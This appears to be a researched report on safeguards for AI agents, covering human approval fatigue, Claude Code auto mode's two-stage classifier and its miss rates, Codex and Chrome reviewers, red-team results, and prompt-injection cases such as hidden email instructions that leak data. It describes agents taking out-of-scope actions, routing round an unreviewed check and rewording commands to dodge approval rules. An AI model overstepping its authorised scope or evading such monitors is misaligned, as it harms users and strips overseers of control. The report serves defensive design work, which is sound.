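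More prominent warnings help mainly when the user can check the problem quickly. When Li and colleagues interrupted participants with an alert about suspicious output, 25% noticed something wrong, compared with 8.6% of those who saw only a notice at the start. The share rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, which are easy to check, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings. These comparisons are rough because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. Some participants who missed the attack also trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took them as a sign that the system was well protected.

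### Reviewers with expertise and time

Technical knowledge alone does not make someone a good reviewer. In Li's study, technical experts noticed 6.8% of the attacks under the weakest warning, while other participants noticed 9.6%. The gap is too small to show that experts are worse, but they were clearly not much better. Awareness of danger did not help either. In Wu's survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. Heavier use of agents may explain this, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

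An expert in a hurry may not read the request at all. One of Salerno's interviewees described the attitude as "I need to deliver this in 3 hours". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends giving oversight to people with the expertise to judge the work, and removing output targets that discourage them from looking closely. A company could go further and give high-risk requests to someone whose job is to review them. That person would work in conditions closer to those in which Yan's and Hossain's participants did fairly well, except that dangerous requests would still be rare.

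The same paper proposes planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A company could then measure its own catch rate, which it can't work out from the approval rate. With 100 planted requests, it could estimate a team's rate to within about ten percentage points. Planted requests also take up reviewers' attention, so there must be few of them, and the system must ensure that approving one has no effect. If the results show that a reviewer misses more after the fiftieth request of the day, the company can pass the queue to someone else before then.

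## Automated reviewers that decide what reaches a person

A company can also reduce the number of requests people see by having a model answer most of them. An automated reviewer is a separate model or classifier that allows, blocks or escalates the actions an agent proposes. Its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code.

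### How auto mode sorts actions

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it sorted actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and undo them through version control.
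3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.

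Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. An explanation could lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and a tool result could contain a prompt injection. If a planted file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user did not ask for it. However, the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

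When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide.

These limits matter because an agent that keeps trying gets several chances. If the classifier misses a share $q$ of harmful actions, and its verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

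$$1 - (1-q)^3.$$

With a miss rate of 17%, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets past the classifier is 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to judge similar attempts the same way and most agents will follow the instruction to find a safer approach.

### Reviewers in Chrome and Codex

Chrome's User Alignment Critic also works without seeing unfiltered web content, the text most likely to mislead it. According to Parker, this separate model receives only metadata about each action the planner proposes and checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

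Chrome's agent is still supposed to pause for the user's approval before making a purchase or sending a message, even if the critic has approved the action. Auto mode, by contrast, runs an approved action unless the user has written a rule that requires a prompt. Parker gives no error rates for the critic, so it is hard to say how much protection it adds.

OpenAI's Codex sends an action to an automated reviewer only when the action would cross the boundary of its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have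 interrupted users 720 times.

In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands and that it cannot catch harm done within the sandbox.

### Error rates by stage

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration:

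| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions that the quick filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. These figures imply that it releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives, along with 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the exfiltration attempts.

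Without it, people would get many more requests. Harmless actions alone would trigger the 20-block limit about once every 235 actions at a false-positive rate of 8.5%, compared with about once every 5,000 at 0.4%.

The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch.

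In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

### What a person would add

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown to its testers. The results, which it published in August 2026, include both totals and the number of commands that only one side caught. That is enough to work out the rest:

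| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a person had also checked every command, the person and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six.

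Letting a person overrule auto mode could allow many more dangerous commands through. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, so if they had made the final decision on every block, only 137 dangerous commands would have been stopped. People would probably take more care if the prompt said that a reviewer had already blocked the action, but Anthropic did not test this. The result is a good reason to return most blocks to the agent, but it also makes handing over to a person after three blocks look like a weaker safeguard.

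The 89% may not carry over to ordinary use, because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands for the test and the classifier's known weakness is judging consent in ambiguous cases. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it tested or how many harmless commands auto mode blocked during the test.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

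### The Apollo and Trajectory Labs evaluations

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of how auto mode handles attacks. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested auto mode on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

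The miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%. The retest is good evidence that the changes did more than block the attacks Apollo had shared. It does not show how auto mode would fare against attackers who study the improved classifier and write new attacks for it. Anthropic points out that the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

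Trajectory Labs ran the trial described earlier, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The trial ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeating a scenario reveals little about untried ones. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Counting only the 72 scenarios, up to 4% of similar scenarios could still work.

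The trial also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks off. The effect of a reviewer was easier to measure in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without review and 5.83% with it, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the Codex figures may already have been out of date.

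The successful attacks on auto mode that Crosley describes came later in August, and show that the zero was specific to the scenarios tested.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs, in which permitted targets sat next to similar ones that belonged to other people or systems. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that affected the wrong targets.

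The exemption for project edits caused part of the problem. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it sometimes edited the project's record of them instead, which the classifier did not review. Among the actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues designed the tasks as a stress test, so these rates are not comparable with the 17% from Anthropic's own sessions.

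Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of three coding agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The automated reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. None of the three reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

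Yang's team also found that reviewers missed out-of-scope actions because they often had no way to know the rule being broken. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. A user might ask an agent to delete old files from a range of support tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own files. Stronger models did not reliably do better, because they could not know the rule either. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer permitted actions.

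These results partly reflect a flaw in the benchmark, which penalises reviewers for not enforcing unstated rules. But under Anthropic's own standard, the classifier should treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so approving the agent's guess is still an error.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran the full tasks with the added sentence, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would leave some limits out. Even so, one question about scope at the start of a task may protect a user better than a dozen approval requests later. Auto mode makes such a question somewhat less likely, since Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that it nudges Claude to continue without asking for clarification.

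A reviewer can be told the limits and still fail to enforce them. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In most of those approvals, it cited the fact that the action was small or could be undone.

### Changes since March 2026

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Runs started from scripts still begin with manual approval, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for the US health-privacy law HIPAA.

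Anthropic has also changed what the classifier receives and what it allows. The classifier now gets the project's standing instructions. By August, it was also getting a report on any unsaved work before judging a command that could discard that work. In March, the default rules blocked agents from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic now allows this by default, though the classifier still checks what the code contains.

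For many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the main model's requests. Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict on it. In March, Claude Code ended a run with nobody to ask once it reached the limit on repeated blocks. It now denies the action and lets the agent continue, so an unattended agent can keep looking for a way past the classifier.

Anthropic has not published new error rates by stage for the current version. The March figures came from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default model is now Sonnet 5.

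### The dispute over replacing human approval

Anthropic made automated review the default because it judged that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Both positions can be right under the earlier cost estimates. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful and each interruption costs 50 cents. If the reviewer catches as few additional harmful actions as Anthropic's testers did, a second check pays for itself only when a harmful action would cost more than about $88,000. If a careful reviewer catches half of what the classifier misses, the break-even point falls to about $9,000. A mistake in a production database could easily cost that much, but most coding mistakes would not.

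In 2025, Meta preferred conventional software guardrails and human approval for agents with all three dangerous properties, and treated oversight by other agents as a subject for research. Anthropic later measured how often people approve dangerous commands, and its results weaken the case for human approval but not for software guardrails.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objected to relying on AI to protect against prompt injections because its decisions are not deterministic. He wanted agents to run in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access. By August, he agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but doubted that any version could stop a harmful package whose installation looks like a normal part of the user's task.

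Pik (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, similarly argues that when one model guards another, the classifier has nothing suspicious to block if an injection leads the agent to propose an action that looks like what the user asked for. The objection is sound, though Pik's company, Backslash, sells additional controls for coding agents.

The agent and the reviewer are both language models, so they may misread a request in the same way. Yang's results offer little evidence that using the same model for both is the main problem. Qwen Code used one model for both and missed 80% of out-of-scope actions, while Codex used two different models and missed 93%, though the comparison is rough because the products reviewed different actions. The six extra catches in Anthropic's experiment suggest that a person can also miss the same things as the classifier.

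A classifier also cannot take responsibility for what it approves. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) accepts responsibility for any damage done when he chose auto mode himself, but notes that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. If the agent then deletes a colleague's data, it is less clear who should answer for it: the user, the employer or Anthropic. Requiring approval would formally make the approver responsible, but a person who approves nearly everything provides very little protection. Pik recommends keeping a separate record of what agents do, which would at least let a company investigate afterwards.

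Users can keep auto mode and still require their own approval for particular commands by writing rules that always trigger a prompt, whatever the classifier would have decided. But these rules match the beginning of a command, so an agent that writes the same command slightly differently can avoid the prompt. For a more reliable check, Anthropic recommends a small program that inspects the whole command before it runs.

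## Which tasks suit restriction, escalation or both

An automated reviewer suits a coding agent, which takes far more actions than a person could check. A chatbot that answers questions from one leaflet takes almost none, so a reviewer would have little to do. Four questions help a designer match the safeguards to the task:

1. Can the designer list the sources the agent needs in advance? If so, restricting it to those sources costs little.
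2. Can the designer list the actions? If so, the agent needs no other tools. The list has to cover details such as the recipient, because an agent with permission to pay bills can pay the wrong person.
3. How often would the agent have to ask a person? Reviewers seem to catch less as requests pile up.
4. Can that person judge the request? If not, asking adds delay without adding protection.

The table gives rough answers to these questions for applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analysed, three hypothetical agents from Meta, a medical pilot in Utah, and two kinds of task that are hard to protect at all. The answers are rough because products of the same kind can differ a lot.

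| Task | Can the sources be listed? | Can the actions be listed? | How often would a person be asked? | Can that person judge? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication-leaflet chatbot | Yes | Yes | Never | No | Restriction |
| Customer-service chatbot | Yes | Yes | When an order changes | Yes | Restriction, some confirmation |
| Diagnosis assistant | Yes | Yes | When the database has no answer | Yes | Restriction, then referral |
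| Résumé screening | No | Yes | Once per shortlist | Partly | Separate handling of each résumé |
| Email and calendar assistant | No | Mostly | Several times a day | Mostly | Both |
| Meta's travel assistant | No | Yes | A few times per trip | Mostly | Both |
| Meta's web researcher | No | No | Too often | Rarely | Restriction on private data |
| Meta's internal coder | Mostly | No | When a filter rejects a source | Partly | Source restriction |
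| General coding agent | No | No | Very often | Often not | Both, at a high cost |
| Acne prescribing in Utah | Mostly | Yes | For every patient at first | Yes | Both |
| Open-ended research with private data | No | No | Too often | Rarely | Neither |
| Long unattended run | Rarely | Rarely | Nobody is there to ask | No | Neither |

### Tasks with closed sources

The medication-leaflet chatbot reads one trusted document and only shows text. Escalation to the patient would be pointless, because a patient who asks whether a drug causes nausea can't judge the answer. The main danger is a wrong answer. If the leaflet mentions a slight chance of nausea, a plain "no" could break the law. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that requiring the model to cite a passage for each answer does not guarantee that the answer is right. Showing the patient only the relevant passages is safer but inflexible,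 so they also suggest having a model summarise those passages without seeing the question.

The furniture retailer's chatbot also works from the company's own documents, but it can file returns and cancel orders. A customer might try to make it cancel someone else's order. The designer can prevent this without requiring human approval by restricting each session to the logged-in customer's data.

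Keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture is harder. A classifier that gives one verdict per message may pass a message that combines a question about sofas with an unrelated request. Allowing only requests on a list is stricter, but the chatbot will refuse reasonable requests that the designer forgot to include. Confirmation works well for cancellations, which are infrequent and easy for the customer to judge. It doesn't prevent a user from coaxing the chatbot into insulting its own company and then posting a screenshot, because the insult involves no tool call.

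The diagnosis assistant, which asks a doctor when its database has no suitable answer, is close to ideal for escalation because the database handles the common cases and the doctor is trained to handle the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry mainly about patients who manipulate what the system says on the doctor's behalf. They would delete the patient's message before the model writes up the diagnosis. The model's own summary of the symptoms could still contain text the patient planted, so the safest version replaces the summary with a form that has no free-text answers. However, the form can't record symptoms it doesn't list.

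Referral still depends on the agent's judgment of whether the database's answer is suitable. If the agent confidently matches a patient to the wrong entry, the doctor never hears about the case. A designer could reduce this risk with a fixed rule that refers patients with certain symptoms, such as chest pain, to a doctor whatever the database contains.

### Résumés and other items that strangers write

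An employer can't restrict résumés to trusted authors, since every applicant writes their own and has a reason to cheat. But the agent can handle each résumé separately. With the map-reduce pattern, an isolated model scores each résumé against the job's criteria and the program ranks the scores, so an instruction in one résumé to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company has no effect.

Applicants can still use hidden text to raise their own scores. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that a particularly good-looking résumé would do the same, but hidden text takes less effort than a good career, and a raised score can push a better candidate off the shortlist. A recruiter who reads the ten shortlisted résumés may catch an applicant whose experience doesn't support the score, but won't see the person who came eleventh. Reading a random sample of the rejected résumés would give the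 employer some idea of how often better candidates lose their place this way.

Employers also want summaries, which are harder to protect. A simpler system finds the résumés most similar to the job requirements without a model reading them, which keeps injections out of the ranking. If a model then summarises the top few, it is exposed to any injections they contain, and an applicant can get into that group by matching a résumé to the public job advertisement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model write a template first, such as a sentence comparing two candidates' years of experience with the difference left blank. Isolated models then extract the numbers, and code subtracts them. An applicant can still insert a false number but cannot rewrite the rest of the comparison.

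The same approach suits an agent that recommends products from customer reviews. If isolated models sort each review into fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", a malicious review counts as only one review and cannot discredit a rival product. However, shoppers miss any details in the reviews that the categories don't cover.

### Mail and calendars

A mail assistant can't do its job with a closed list of sources, because anyone can send an email or an invitation. Its actions are easier to list, since it sends, moves and deletes messages and manages appointments. Users can tolerate confirming these actions because they expect the requests and know the people involved. An assistant that sends ten messages a day requires ten quick decisions, while a coding agent can require hundreds.

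Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a data leak that even a careful user might approve. An outsider emails a question, and the user asks the assistant to reply with the requested information. Hidden instructions in the email make the assistant search for further confidential material and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The approval screen shows the correct recipient and correct visible text.

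When an agent searches a mailbox to reply to an email, the designer has to narrow what goes into the draft, for example by limiting the search to one project's messages. A fixed plan does not help, because it already includes searching the mailbox and replying to the sender. A quarantined model does not help either if it drafts the reply with both the attacker's email and the private material in its context.

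Some requests refer to people the user doesn't name. For "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", the assistant might work out who they are from recent meetings. Showing the user every name on one approval screen is better than asking for approval of each message separately. The user is likely to spot a stranger on a short list, but may be less likely to notice that a colleague is missing.

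Confirmation also covers only actions. An attacker may want the assistant to hide a message, and the assistant can leave it out of a summary without anyone's approval.

### Coding agents

Both safeguards reduce an agent's usefulness most in coding, because a coding agent is useful when it can read unfamiliar material and act without interruption. It needs documentation, software packages and examples from across the internet.

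In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for coding, a quarantined model reads outside documentation and converts it into a bare description of the functions a package offers, with strict limits such as 30 characters for a name. An injection is unlikely to survive this restriction, but it also removes the explanations and examples, which programmers often need more than the list of functions.

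Asking developers to approve a coding agent's actions takes a lot of their time because there are so many actions. It also often fails, because the harm can be in the code itself and a developer may approve it as an ordinary edit. A sandbox with an automated reviewer, like the one in Codex, reduces the number of requests, but someone still has to inspect the finished code before it runs anywhere important.

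Database agents raise a milder version of the same problem. An agent that answers business questions may write a query, check the result and try again. If the user had to approve each step, 20 questions with four attempts each and three databases per attempt would produce 240 approval requests. The designer can instead let generated code process the results without showing them to the model. This keeps text planted in the database from steering the agent, but the agent can no longer notice when a result doesn't answer the question.

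### What each of Meta's agents gives up

Meta applies its Rule of Two to three hypothetical agents and restricts a different property in each. The travel assistant reads the open web and has the user's private information, so Meta restricts its external actions. A person must confirm every reservation or deposit, and the agent may visit only web addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it composed.

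A traveller can easily judge a price and a date, but would find it much harder to tell why the agent chose one hotel over another. A hotel's description could include an instruction to always book that hotel. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this attack on a booking assistant and propose that an isolated model assess third-party content while the main agent follows a fixed plan. Combining this design with Meta's confirmation step would protect the choice of hotel better than confirmation alone.

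Meta's web research agent has restricted access to private data because it has to fill in forms and send many requests to unfamiliar sites, and a person could not usefully approve each one. It runs in a sandboxed browser with no saved logins and receives little private information beyond the user's prompt. The prompt can still contain private data, such as the user's medical history, which is presumably why Meta also wants the product to tell users how it might share what they enter.

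The internal coder can change a company's production systems, so it isn't allowed to read untrustworthy inputs. A filter checks who wrote each item before the agent reads it. If the filter wrongly excludes something, a person can review it and give the agent access. Escalation here applies to what the agent reads instead of what it does, which keeps the number of requests down. If the agent needs 500 documents in a day and the filter wrongly rejects 2% of them, reviewers get ten requests.

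Those ten are not easy, though, because the reviewer has to decide whether a document contains a hidden instruction. The filter can also pass outside text that an employee has pasted into a file, because the file's recorded author is the employee. The coding agent can still change production systems, so its own mistakes could do as much damage as an attack. Meta calls human approval a valuable extra layer for this agent but expects developers to minimise it for speed.

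### Prescribing acne treatments in Utah

A pilot in Utah combines a short list of permitted actions with human review that loosens in stages. The start-up Nolla Health began the pilot on 5 October 2026, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Patients upload photos of their face and answer health questions, and an AI system chooses an acne treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can select only from preapproved treatment pathways. The pilot serves adults, covers only treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne. Patients who need other medications or are not improving go to Nolla's clinicians.

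The review has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. For about the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

Only the first stage is escalation in the strict sense, because after it the agent acts without waiting for a human's answer. Reviewing decisions afterwards is reasonable for a cream, because a physician who finds a mistake the next day can tell the patient to stop using it. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug whose first dose could do lasting harm.

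One hundred patients are too few to rule out uncommon errors. If the physicians found no serious mistakes among them, the true rate could still be about 3%. The weekly samples are better at detecting a problem across many patients than at protecting any one of them. If a share $e$ of prescriptions is wrong and a physician checks $n$ of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong prescription is

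$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

If 1% of the agent's outputs are wrong and a physician checks 20 each week, the chance that at least one wrong output is among those checked is 18% in one week and 55% over four weeks. To catch the error, the physician also has to recognise it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, adds legal limits for its 12-month term. Nolla may provide only the services in its proposal, and any amendment needs every party's signature. The company may not sell patients' data and may share it only for listed purposes, such as filling a prescription. Its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. These terms cannot block an action the way a software restriction can, but they give Nolla a financial reason to keep the software restrictions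 working. The contract also states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive only its own rules. She asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

When the pilot started, Nolla supplied the performance figures, and said clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. More informative results come from an older Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. After about three months, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. At that point, a practitioner still authorised every request. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought these were unlikely to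 harm typical users.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it would have been about 95.5% if the second physician had decided by coin toss.

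The 91% figure is more useful, and the physicians evidently did not approve everything automatically. State of Utah slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. But agreement does not show how many harmful renewals a physician would catch, especially after seeing the AI's recommendation. The sample was also small, and the physicians supplied the data themselves.

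TechTarget reports that the AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician. Doctronic's physicians would still handle these cases even if the company stopped reviewing the renewals the AI recommends. That may be a good result, since these are the cases where a physician can add the most.

Both pilots restrict actions more tightly than information. A system with a short list of drugs can still choose badly if it doesn't know what else the patient takes. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on renewals considers requiring access to the patient's electronic health record, but recommends only encouraging it. It gives the limited list of drugs as one reason a missing record may be acceptable. That reasoning is sensible for acne creams but weakens as the list grows. Doctors have also objected to the renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*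 (2026) answers a letter of concern from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board.

### Tasks that fit neither safeguard

Suppose a patient with a rare disease wants an agent to read their medical records and search the web for suitable treatments. The useful pages could be anywhere, so the designer cannot list the sources in advance. Each search may reveal something private, and the next search depends on the results of the last. The patient could approve every search, but there might be hundreds, and few patients could tell which details a search needs.

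Escalation is harder to use in long unattended runs. An agent that reorganises a company's files overnight may reach a decision that only a person should make when nobody is awake to make it. The agent can wait, which stops the work, or save up its requests, in which case someone might find 60 of them in the morning and be strongly tempted to approve them all.

The designer of such a task can split it, drop a capability or accept the risk.

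Splitting a task between agents often works better than it first appears. The patient could have one agent research the disease on the open web without access to the records. A second agent, which cannot send anything out, could then compare the resulting report with the records. Planted text in the report might still mislead the second agent, but could not make it leak the records. If the second agent needs another search, it can propose one short question for the patient to check and pass on. The patient then has a handful of approvals to read instead of an unmanageable hundreds. The drawback is that the research agent cannot follow up on a detail that appears only in the records.

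For the overnight task, the agent can do all its work on a copy of the files, and a person can decide in the morning whether to replace the originals. That decision isn't easy, because the person has to review a night's worth of changes at once. This approach works best when code can check most of the result, for example by confirming that no file has disappeared.

Dropping a capability is simpler. The patient could replace the open web with a fixed collection of medical journals, but would miss whatever the journals don't cover. The overnight agent could suggest a new arrangement without moving anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly recommend that the whole industry build agents for particular applications. Users who bought a general assistant to avoid managing several narrow ones may disagree.

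Accepting the risk is reasonable when the possible loss is small, and a designer can estimate the risk first. Suppose an unattended agent takes 2,000 actions, one in 1,000 would be harmful, and an automated reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's early test on overeager actions. The chance that at least one harmful action gets through is

$$1-(1-0.001\times0.17)^{2000}\approx 29\%.$$

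The harm rate is invented, and the formula treats the actions as independent. Still, a reviewer that seems reliable on a single action can leave a substantial risk over a whole night. Someone might accept a 29% chance of a muddled photo collection, particularly with a backup, but few companies should accept that risk for their customer database.
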